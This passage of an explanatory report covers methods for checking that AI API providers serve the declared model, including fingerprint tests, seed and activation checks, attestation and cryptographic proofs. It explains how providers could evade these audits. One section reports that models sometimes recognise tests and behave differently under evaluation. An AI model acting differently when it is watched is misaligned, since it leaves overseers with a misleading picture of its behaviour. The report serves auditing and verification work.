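Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could recognise the prompts, which come from the public WildChat dataset, or the 30-token limit on answers, which is unusually short for a chat. An auditor who expects a provider to try to evade the test would do better to use unpublished conversations and normal answer lengths. These changes would not fix the test's weakness on 8-bit copies.

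*KBF* uses harmless questions that an auditor can replace cheaply. The originals are fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an obscure chemical. *KBF* also tried four other formats, including one in which a cheap model rewrote the questions in plain language and the auditor sent them one at a time. Each format caught all ten substitutions tried on five models and raised no false alarms in five controls. This suggests the method depends on the facts rather than the wording, so an auditor can keep changing the wording.

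Disguising the audit by sending questions one at a time takes ten times as many requests, and the auditor has to check again that the declared model answers consistently in the new format. The subject matter may still give the audit away, since few customers ask hundreds of questions about boiling points and the half-lives of drugs. *KBF* doesn't claim to work against a provider that recognises its questions perfectly.

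### Accounts that look ordinary

Disguising a test question doesn't help if the provider knows that it came from an auditor's account, so the CISPA auditors, like CCMI, bought as ordinary customers. *IMMACULATE* also relies on the provider being unable to tell an auditor from a normal user.

The auditor's account also has to resemble those of the customers it is meant to represent. *KBF* checked seven resellers that each sold two Claude models at a lower and a higher price. For Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged the cheaper offer at five resellers and the more expensive one at only one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged the cheaper offer at two and the more expensive one at one. Seven resellers are too few for a precise estimate, but an auditor who had bought only the higher-priced access would have missed most of the discrepancies.

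*KBF* flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the flagged endpoints were for Claude models. Their sellers either did not recognise the test questions or did not act on them. The other 21 endpoints may serve the advertised model, or their sellers may have evaded the test.

Auditing the 59 accounts needed to catch a provider that cheats 5 per cent of its customers would cost about 40 dollars, even at the highest price *KBF* recorded. Opening that many accounts under separate names and payment methods would be much harder and might break the provider's terms. An auditor could instead recruit existing customers to add a few test questions to their normal work. Their accounts would have a genuine history, but the provider could still recognise the questions.

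### Checks on replies already received

An auditor can also choose what to test after the answers have arrived. This restores the order of events that protects cashmere buyers, because the provider has to decide how to treat each request before anyone knows whether it will be part of a test. The requests are real, so the auditor doesn't need to disguise them.

With an open-weight model, customers could do this themselves. The rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt, so customers could run it on a random sample of their saved conversations. They would need to know the temperature and any text the provider added to the prompts. They would also need enough computing power to run the model, or an outside auditor they trusted with private conversations.

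Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a much more sensitive check. It relies on the fact that a computer's random numbers are not truly random. A generator that starts from the same number, called the *seed*, always produces the same sequence. Someone who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the declared model should have picked at each position:

1. The customer sends a request with a seed σ, and the provider returns an answer.
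2. Later, the verifier runs an authentic copy of the model on the prompt and the answer together. At each position, the copy gives every possible token i a score, ℓᵢ.
3. The verifier uses the seed to generate the same random number gᵢ for each token as the provider should have used, and calculates zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where T is the temperature. The declared model should have picked the token with the highest z.
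4. If the provider returned a different token, t, the verifier records the shortfall δ = max zᵢ − zₜ. It then averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest installations.

Suppose the declared model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the model adds these to the scores and picks "no", by 2.4 to 2.1. A cheaper model that scored them at 2.2 and 1.2 would pick "yes", by 2.3 to 2.1. Both answers are plausible for the declared model, so a verifier without the seed would learn little from the "yes". A verifier with the seed would record a shortfall of 0.3, the gap between the declared model's totals for "no" and "yes".

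In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's, and rounding caused the remaining mismatches. The check separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or about a page of text. Detecting a subtler change, in which only the model's running record of the conversation is stored at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Verification also takes less computing time than generation, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

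The method requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models. The provider must also accept a seed and disclose how its software picks tokens. If only auditors set seeds, a provider could recognize a test by its seed, so every customer would need to set one. No seed is needed at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could serve the declared model at that setting and a worse one at all others.

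For closed models, *IMMACULATE* proposes that the auditor demand a mathematical proof after receiving the answer. In its example, the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests, and the check never flags an honest answer but catches only 1 per cent of dishonest ones. Each audited request therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, and the auditor needs about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of doing so. A large service could easily prove that many, but it has to agree to do so first. The auditor also still sends its own requests, so the provider might recognise them before answering. Recognising them would be harder if ordinary customers could demand proofs for their past replies.

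### When the model recognises the test

Even if the provider doesn't switch models, the model itself can recognise an evaluation and behave differently as a result. During some tests, models have written that they thought they were being tested.

A model that behaves differently when a request looks like a test is still the declared model. Its weights define one distribution, P(y | x), and the prompt x includes whatever makes the request look like a test. Suppose the model is careful when it answers an obvious safety exam and careless when it answers a similar request from a customer. A service running an authentic copy will do the same, so it will match the reference on both prompts and should pass an identity test.

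A model may detect a test and behave differently even when the provider doesn't know about the test. A developer that runs its own weights on its own computers can be certain that nobody has switched the model, but its safety tests may still give a misleading picture of how the model behaves with customers.

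## References and models that change

A test can only show that a sample differs from something else. To conclude that the label is false, the tester needs an authentic example of the declared product, and the product must not have changed since the tester obtained that example. Fibre laboratories can largely meet both requirements. For language models, access to an authentic example depends on who holds the weights, and the provider can change the model at any time.

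### SGS's fibre library

Most laboratories keep samples of "known" fibres for training operators and comparing doubtful specimens. Ainsworth and Zhang warn that sellers can substitute wool or yak at any stage from raw cashmere to spun yarn, so fibre bought as pure cashmere is not a safe reference. SGS therefore began collecting fibre directly from animals. An employee or agent certifies the details of each animal, and collectors follow a written procedure to ensure that they sample a suitable range from each herd. When Ainsworth and Zhang described the library, it held fibre from about 60 animals, mostly cashmere goats from different parts of China.

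SGS planned to store images of each fibre with measurements of its diameter and scales. It would also record any dyeing, bleaching or damage, since these can change how an authentic fibre looks.

If SGS had picked 60 goats at random from the world's herds, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one goat of any type that made up 5 per cent of the total. But its collection is mainly Chinese, which makes it a poor guide to Iranian cashmere. Breeders also cross cashmere goats with Angora goats, which grow mohair, to produce an intermediate fibre called cashgora, and mills keep introducing modified wools. The library therefore becomes less representative of what is on sale, although its fibres remain authentic as they age. SGS can fix this by collecting from more animals.

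### Who holds the authentic model

**Open weights.** Anyone can download an open model's weights and use the file's hash to check that they haven't changed, so the reference can last for years. But the weights need software to run, and a faulty setup makes a bad reference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a free program for serving models. In one run of a Moonshot test, the official API made 1,286 calls to software tools, all in the correct format. The published weights did so badly on vLLM's default setup that the write-up called the result "broken". An auditor who had used that setup as the reference might have wrongly accused every host that ran the model properly.

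When a reseller sells access to a closed-weight model, the reference is the developer's official API, which can change during the audit. If the developer updates its model on Tuesday, an honest reseller's answers on Wednesday will differ from the official answers the auditor collected on Monday. *KBF* therefore lets the auditor prepare new questions for each version. The auditor also has to trust the route to the reference. *KBF* reached its reference models through the router OpenRouter, with the provider fixed and automatic switching turned off, so it relied on OpenRouter to follow those instructions. An auditor with an account at the developer could query the official API directly and would not have to rely on a router.

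When a developer serves its own closed weights, no outsider has an authentic copy, so outsiders can compare the service only with its own earlier answers. This comparison can reveal a change, but it can't detect a quantised copy that the developer has served since launch. A change proves a broken promise only if the weights changed under a dated model name, because an alias is allowed to move to a newer version.

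### Moonshot's checks on outside hosts

The developer of an open-weight model has its own reasons to check hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI announced in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. Its test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of the official API.

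The test produces two scores. One is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. The other measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official one:

F1 = 2B / (2B + H + O),

where B is the number of requests on which both call a tool, H the number on which only the host does, and O the number on which only the official API does.

Even the official API doesn't score 100 per cent on F1, because its answers vary. It averaged 76 per cent in repeated runs of the K2 Thinking model, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73. For an earlier version, K2 0905, the average was 84 and the pass mark was 80. The table gives some results from 15 November 2025.

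| Model | Service | Tool calls | F1 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Official API | 1,958 | – | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | 73% or more | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| K2 0905 | Official API | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
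| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Two of the 11 outside hosts missed the F1 pass mark for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 missed it for K2 0905. NovitaAI missed by less than a point, which is weak evidence of a fault. Nebius's result is much stronger evidence, because its model called tools half as often as the official one.

The format errors were probably innocent. Four hosts of K2 0905 scored between 72 and 73 per cent, close to the scores of two free programs that many hosts use, vLLM (76 per cent) and SGLang (73 per cent). The four hosts had probably left out a feature that stops the model from choosing tokens that would break the format. Moonshot advised them to add it.

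Some of the test requests also contained wrongly formatted labels from earlier tool calls. The official API corrected these before they reached the model, but outside hosts passed them on unchanged. Moonshot's reference therefore included a repair step that was not part of the published weights, and hosts could lose points for not having it. Moonshot later corrected the labels in the test.

A broader version of the verifier came out in 2026 with the K2.6 model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the verifier first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then tests images, tool calls, programming and competition mathematics. Long answers to the mathematics problems can expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 graphics processors, far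 more than an outside fingerprint test needs.

Moonshot also sells access to K2, so, like CCMI, it benefits when its competitors fail. But it has published the testing program and half of the original tool-call requests, which hosts can use to check their results. A dishonest host could also use them to recognise the test.

### Updates, aliases, faults and swaps

When a service's answers change, the provider may have announced an update, moved an alias to a newer version, made a mistake in running the model, or secretly swapped it. These causes can look the same from outside, so an auditor should read the provider's notices before drawing conclusions.

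Aliases can switch to a different model at short notice. ModelsLab (2026) reports that a Gemini name ending in "-latest" switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 6 March 2026, eight days after Google said it would retire the previous version.

Dated names are safer, but providers can redirect them too. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a customer requested the 25 March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and received an answer marked as coming from the 6 May version. According to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May version as well. Developers usually reserve the right to withdraw previews, but a researcher who recorded only the requested name would have reported the wrong model.

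The model name returned with an answer can also reveal rerouting. In February 2026, a subscriber to OpenAI's programming tool Codex noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The logs quoted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI reroutes requests when an automatic filter suspects a cyberattack, and that ordinary programming often triggers the filter. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute all requests from an account.

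Vaughan says that Codex displays a notice when this rerouting happens, though a customer may miss it. The returned model name is useful evidence when the provider is honest, but a provider that wanted to conceal a swap could return the declared model's name.

### Anthropic's three faults

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults:

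- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8 per cent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and programs contained obvious errors.
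- **Dropped tokens.** In late August, Anthropic rewrote part of the software that picks tokens and removed an earlier workaround. This exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token. If a model gives one token a probability of 75 per cent and another 25 per cent, losing the first means that it always picks the second.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that misrouting reached 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some customers therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

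An auditor would have struggled to catch the misrouting early. With 0.8 per cent of queries misrouted, an auditor would need 373 independent queries for a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one wrong server, and sticky routing makes queries from one account far from independent. Anthropic had trouble too, despite having the weights and the servers. Its standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status notice, still listed only two faults on 9 September.

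Rare but serious errors can have little effect on an average score, so Wu and colleagues measure a host's average departure from the reference separately from its extreme departures. They found that services can rank differently on the two measures.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this from Claude's answers, although the detailed technical account makes it more believable. Outsiders could have detected a problem by comparing Anthropic's API with the same models on Google's cloud service, where misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests and the other two faults did not occur. A second official seller can therefore serve as a reference for a closed model, but only for problems the two sellers do not share.

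Claude users complained again in March and April 2026, but this time the API was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the products built around the models. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make Claude Code faster, and explained this to users in the product. A bug then made the program repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic also added a system prompt instruction to keep most final responses under 100 words, and one evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. An audit of the API would have missed all three changes, so an auditor has to test the product that customers use.

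### Watching for change

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT, in a study that drew wide attention. In one test, GPT-4 went from usually calling prime numbers prime to usually calling them composite. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The older version tended to answer "prime" whatever the number, and the newer one tended to answer "composite", so the model's behaviour had changed without the loss of mathematical ability that many readers had inferred. OpenAI sold the two versions under different dated names, so the study did not show that the company had broken a promise.

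Benchmarks of that kind are too expensive to repeat every hour. The one-token test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, whose prompt is the single letter "x", would cost 14 cents a year to run hourly at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues.

The researchers used this method to watch 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Without confirmation from providers, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or what caused them. One appears to have been only a superficial change to how the service displayed its tokens.

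None of the 37 suspected changes involved OpenAI. The researchers had watched 19 of its endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, which is enough to suggest that changes were uncommon but not to rule them out. If each endpoint changed 0.43 times a year on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no change in that time. The average across all providers was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

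*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. The auditor looks for prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a small change to the weights raises one of the scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which is nearly impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99 per cent. The auditor therefore sets the temperature as low as possible and watches for prompts that used to get two different answers and now always get the same one.

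To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Each later check sends five of these prompts, again three times each. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but if the prompts are independent, all five will do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to another model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January. DeepSeek-V3 also changed at two other hosts around the time Together redirected requests for it to a newer release. Those hosts may have made the same switch, but the test could not confirm it.

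Both methods work best as a first warning. For an open-weight model, the auditor can follow an alarm with a full comparison against the published weights. A provider that wanted to avoid alarms could return stored answers to the prompt "x", so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

### The cost of repeated testing

If an auditor tests an honest provider every week at the 5 per cent level and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

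1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93 per cent.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem in a common way of monitoring AI products. The monitor ran a 5 per cent test on the most recent data after each new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. Consecutive tests shared most of their data, so their results were far from independent, which is probably why the rate was below 93 per cent.

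The auditor could divide the 5 per cent limit by 52 and use about 0.1 per cent each week, which keeps the chance of a false accusation over the year below 5 per cent. But each weekly test would then be less likely to catch a real change, and the auditor would have to decide in advance how many tests to run. *Log Probability Tracking* instead reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Hourly tests at the 5 per cent level would have raised roughly 19,000 false alarms over the same period.

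A sequential test lets the auditor look at the results after every answer without raising the overall error rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains it as a series of bets against the provider's honesty. The auditor begins with a stake of 1. After each answer y, the stake W changes to

W × R(y) / P(y),

where P(y) is the probability of that answer from the declared model and R(y) its probability from a suspected substitute.

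In the earlier yes-or-no example, the declared model says "yes" 75 per cent of the time and the substitute 50 per cent. A "yes" multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, and a "no" doubles it. If the provider is honest, the average multiplier is 0.75 × ⅔ + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. By a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939, the stake then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who waits for 20 before accusing the provider therefore runs no more than that risk of a false accusation, however long the monitoring lasts. If the substitute is answering, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 20 answers on average.

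The test takes longer to detect cheating if the provider starts out honest and cheats later. During 100 honest answers, the stake would typically shrink to about two millionths, and the auditor would then need about 110 answers from the substitute rather than 21. CUSUM, a method the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by raising the stake back to 1 whenever an answer leaves it below 1.

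With that change, an honest provider will eventually set off a false alarm, so the auditor has to decide how often that is acceptable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a choice between fewer false alarms and faster detection. In the yes-or-no example, an alarm threshold of 10,000 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 answers apart on average, and the auditor would still detect the substitute after roughly 64 answers.

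These guarantees cover only chance variation, so an honest provider can still set off an alarm by moving to new graphics processors that slightly change every answer.

If a monitor uses a second language model to grade the answers, that grader can change too. Li's solution resembles SGS's library: the auditor keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and regularly has the grader score them again. The monitored service can't affect those answers, so if their grades change, the grader has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method detected the switch in all 60 trials and never reported it as a change in the service.

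## Proof that does not depend on sampling

Ordinary tests use samples of a service's output, so a provider that recognises the tests can pass them while cheating everyone else. An alternative is to check how the seller made the product. Textile companies do this with records that trace fibre from the herd to the garment. An AI provider could supply evidence about the computation that produced each reply.

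### Records from herd to garment

In a 2002 filing with the FTC, the textile company Amicale described testing cashmere at each purchase, sorting and shipment. Fibre changes hands or moves between lots at these points, so someone could switch it.

Records can expose some frauds without a microscope. A mill that bought 1,000 kilograms of dehaired cashmere cannot honestly sell 1,100 kilograms of pure cashmere yarn. But if the mill secretly sold 100 kilograms of the cashmere and replaced it with wool, its recorded purchases and sales would still match. A laboratory has to examine the fibre before and after spinning to find that switch. A buyer can then use the records to work out who had the fibre in between.

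A hash makes a file of weights easier to trace than a bale of fibre. But an API customer never receives the file, so they need some reason to believe what the provider says about it.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and weights it has loaded. Nvidia's recent data-centre graphics processors can take part in one. In outline, the process has five steps:

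1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and a hash of the software that runs them.
2. When the machine starts, the secure hardware hashes the software it loads. That software hashes the weights before using them and adds the result to the record.
3. The customer sends the machine a new random number. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and the key that the machine uses for encrypted connections.
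4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hashes against the published ones. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
5. The customer sends requests over a connection that uses the key in the report.

Without the last step, a provider could keep one honest machine to produce reports and answer customers from a cheaper one.

Cai and colleagues measured what this protection costs by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with and without it.

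| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −3% |

The last row matters most to a provider that charges by the token and serves many customers together. Such a provider would need about 3 per cent more hardware to produce the same amount of text. The experiment used a small model on a single processor, so it leaves out the overhead that a large model would add by having to protect traffic between processors.

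### What the customer has to trust

The customer has to trust the chip maker, because anyone who obtains a valid signing key can sign a false report. The provider is well placed to try, since it houses the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's guarantee. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published one such attack, TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment on the memory of Intel and AMD servers to extract signing keys. Attestation therefore protects much better against a careless host, or a dishonest employee without access to the hardware, than against a host willing to tamper with its own machines.

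Each published hash must also correspond to a known model. This is easy to check for an open model. For a closed one, a matching hash shows only that the provider is still using the same file. An independent evaluator must have tested that file to show that it is the model described in the developer's system card.

The software needs inspection too. A program could load the correct weights, report their hash, and then convert them to 4 bits or forward difficult requests to another machine. The program's own hash would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a customer who didn't know what the program did. For this reason, Cai and colleagues say attestation requires open-source components.

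Finally, the reply has to come from the attested machine. A customer who receives replies through a router can't be sure of that, so the machine would also have to sign each reply. The customer could then check the reply no matter who delivered it.

### Rerunning the model

A verifier who has the model's weights can repeat part of the calculation instead of relying on secure hardware. Karvonen and colleagues' seed check does this using only the text. In other methods, the provider also records some *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token.

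A full record of the last layer's output would be too big. Llama-3.1-8B's last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. For one token in every 32, the provider finds the 128 largest of these numbers and encodes their positions and values in a polynomial. Large values work best because rounding disturbs them least. The verifier later runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the same positions hold roughly the same values.

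The comparison mainly counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the power of two that sets a number's approximate size. A reply fails if more than 38 exponents differ. Across different graphics processors and serving software, genuine replies never had more than 28 mismatches, while replies from a different model had at least 125. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches. The method also distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit calculation, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit.

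Karvonen and colleagues use a more sensitive record. The provider and the verifier each compress the activations to a few numbers by multiplying them by the same random matrix, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. This method detected 4-bit copies from as few as two tokens, compared with about 300 when the verifier had only the text and the seed.

A provider could get around a check of activation records by letting a cheap model write the reply, then running the finished text through the declared model and handing over genuine activations. The provider could still avoid most of the declared model's cost this way, because a model takes much less time to read a finished text than to write one. Karvonen and colleagues argue instead that a cheat who has to run the declared model anyway saves nothing. The seed check can detect the substitution, because the cheap model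 would often pick different tokens from those the seed requires. Using both checks is therefore better than using either alone.

The verifier also has to know the whole prompt. If the provider has secretly added a system prompt, the rerun usually won't match the reply, and the verifier may not be able to tell whether the cause is the hidden prompt or a different model. Customers cannot run this check on a closed model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes fixing the weights and activations in short cryptographic strings, so that a customer could check a few of them without rerunning the model.

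### Zero-knowledge proofs

A full cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without relying on secure hardware or requiring the provider to give anyone a copy of the weights to run. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string that fixes them much as a hash does. For each reply, it proves that the committed weights produce that reply from the prompt.

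Such proofs are possible because some calculations are much easier to check than to perform. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a verifier can pick a random list of numbers, r, and check whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims that the last number is 51. If r is (1, 2), multiplying r by B and then by A gives (63, 143), while multiplying r by the claimed product gives (63, 145), which exposes the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, whereas computing the product the usual way takes 69 billion.

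A provider that knew r in advance could choose a wrong answer that passed. Proof systems therefore make the provider commit to its results first, then derive the random numbers from a hash of those commitments. The provider is then like a seller who learns how the buyer will test a sweater only when it is too late to alter it. Actual proofs use more elaborate checks because the customer doesn't have the matrices. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing about the matrices except that they satisfy the claim.

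### Current proof systems

In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. The largest model proved since then is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves runs of this model in about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. One earlier system had also proved this model, but it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

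Two other recent systems handle smaller models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces proofs for replies from models with around 30 billion weights. The start-up Attestable announced a prover in August 2026 and tested it on Gemma 4 31B.

| System | Model | Tokens per second on one processor | Proving time compared with running the model | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 110 | 72 to 94 times | 19 MB | 17 s |
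| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 41 to 50 times | 141 MB | 19 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | not published | 5 to 8 MB | under 1 s |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because each developer chose a different baseline. Solberg's baseline is a special, provable version of the model. FlashProve's is an ordinary 8-bit service reading a text of the same length, and models read text faster than they write it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, after which it can prove roughly 16 million requests.

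The systems also prove different things. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only whether the next token is the model's first choice. The text in the window could therefore have come from any model. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Solberg's proofs cover every token, the random choices and where the reply ends, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

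The tradeoff is that each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, and after about 20,000 proofs an observer could recover a closed model's weights. This is not a problem for open models. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, so the developer of a closed model could use them.

Both systems produce proofs for a modified model, which they convert to whole-number arithmetic. They do this because a proof needs a calculation with one right answer, and the rounding in ordinary serving software varies with the hardware and the workload. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same first choice of token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8 to 9.4 per cent of positions, depending on the text. A provider would have to serve the converted model, and customers would have to accept it as the declared model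 even though it departs from the original as a quantised copy does.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes keeping the ordinary model and proving only a random selection of its steps, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks will all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

When half the computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability needs to be this small because a provider could keep generating proofs until the checks happened to miss. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider would have less than one chance in two trillion of succeeding. To be just as reliable when only 10 per cent is wrong, the system needs 691 checks, which makes proving take 6.6 times as much work.

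At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song considers this unattractive because the provider would have to keep both models running. Ordinary dilution, in which the provider sends some whole requests to a cheaper model, would fail because all of the computation for those replies would be wrong. The system also commits the provider to its hidden system prompt without revealing the prompt. But the system's main test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and one proof took 450 seconds.

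A proof is reliable only if the program that checks it is correct. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in the Lean proof language and wrote one of FlashProve's two verifiers in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. The verifier should reject any false proof caused by an error in that program, but the error could still leak information about the weights.

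### What each method covers

| | Attestation | Rerunning the model | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Yes, if the attested software cannot convert the weights | 4-bit easily; 8-bit with a few thousand tokens | Yes, for systems that prove the whole calculation |
| Dilution | Yes, if every reply is tied to an attested machine | Yes, from a random sample of replies | Yes, if customers can demand a proof of any reply |
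| Changed system prompt | Only if the attested software controls the prompt | Yes, if the verifier knows the declared prompt | Yes, if the proof covers the full prompt |
| Closed weights | Yes | Only for someone the developer trusts with them | Yes, if the proof hides the weights |
| On sale by late 2026 | Yes, mainly for open models | No separate service needed for some open models | Only at an early stage |

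Attestation is the furthest along commercially. Tinfoil, an American start-up, began selling access to open-weight models on attested machines in 2025, with software that lets customers check the attestation reports. Large companies also use attestation, but not necessarily to show customers which model they are getting. According to noze, machines in Google's Private AI Compute receive their credentials only after Google itself confirms that their measurements match its "internal reference values". The system also covers Google's own AI chips, which weakens Song's objection that attestation ties providers to particular graphics processors.

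Customers can already rerun an open model's replies at a temperature of zero, but at other temperatures they need the host's cooperation. To make that easier, Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts adopt a common procedure for picking tokens. Activation records require changes to the host's software. Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, has used them to check computers that outsiders contribute to its training runs, which is different from checking a paid API.

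Attestable is the closest to a commercial proof service, but it labelled its August results as alpha and limited texts to 16,000 tokens. According to noze, it had not named its proof system, so customers could not examine the basis for trusting its proofs. Anthropic released FlashProve as an open-source prototype and called it "intermediate progress".

### Why a provider might refuse

An honest provider could have good reasons to decline to provide such proof. A proof that costs 72 times as much as running the model would make most services unaffordable. Attestation is much cheaper, but the provider would have to open its serving software to inspection, and competitors would see the techniques that make it fast.

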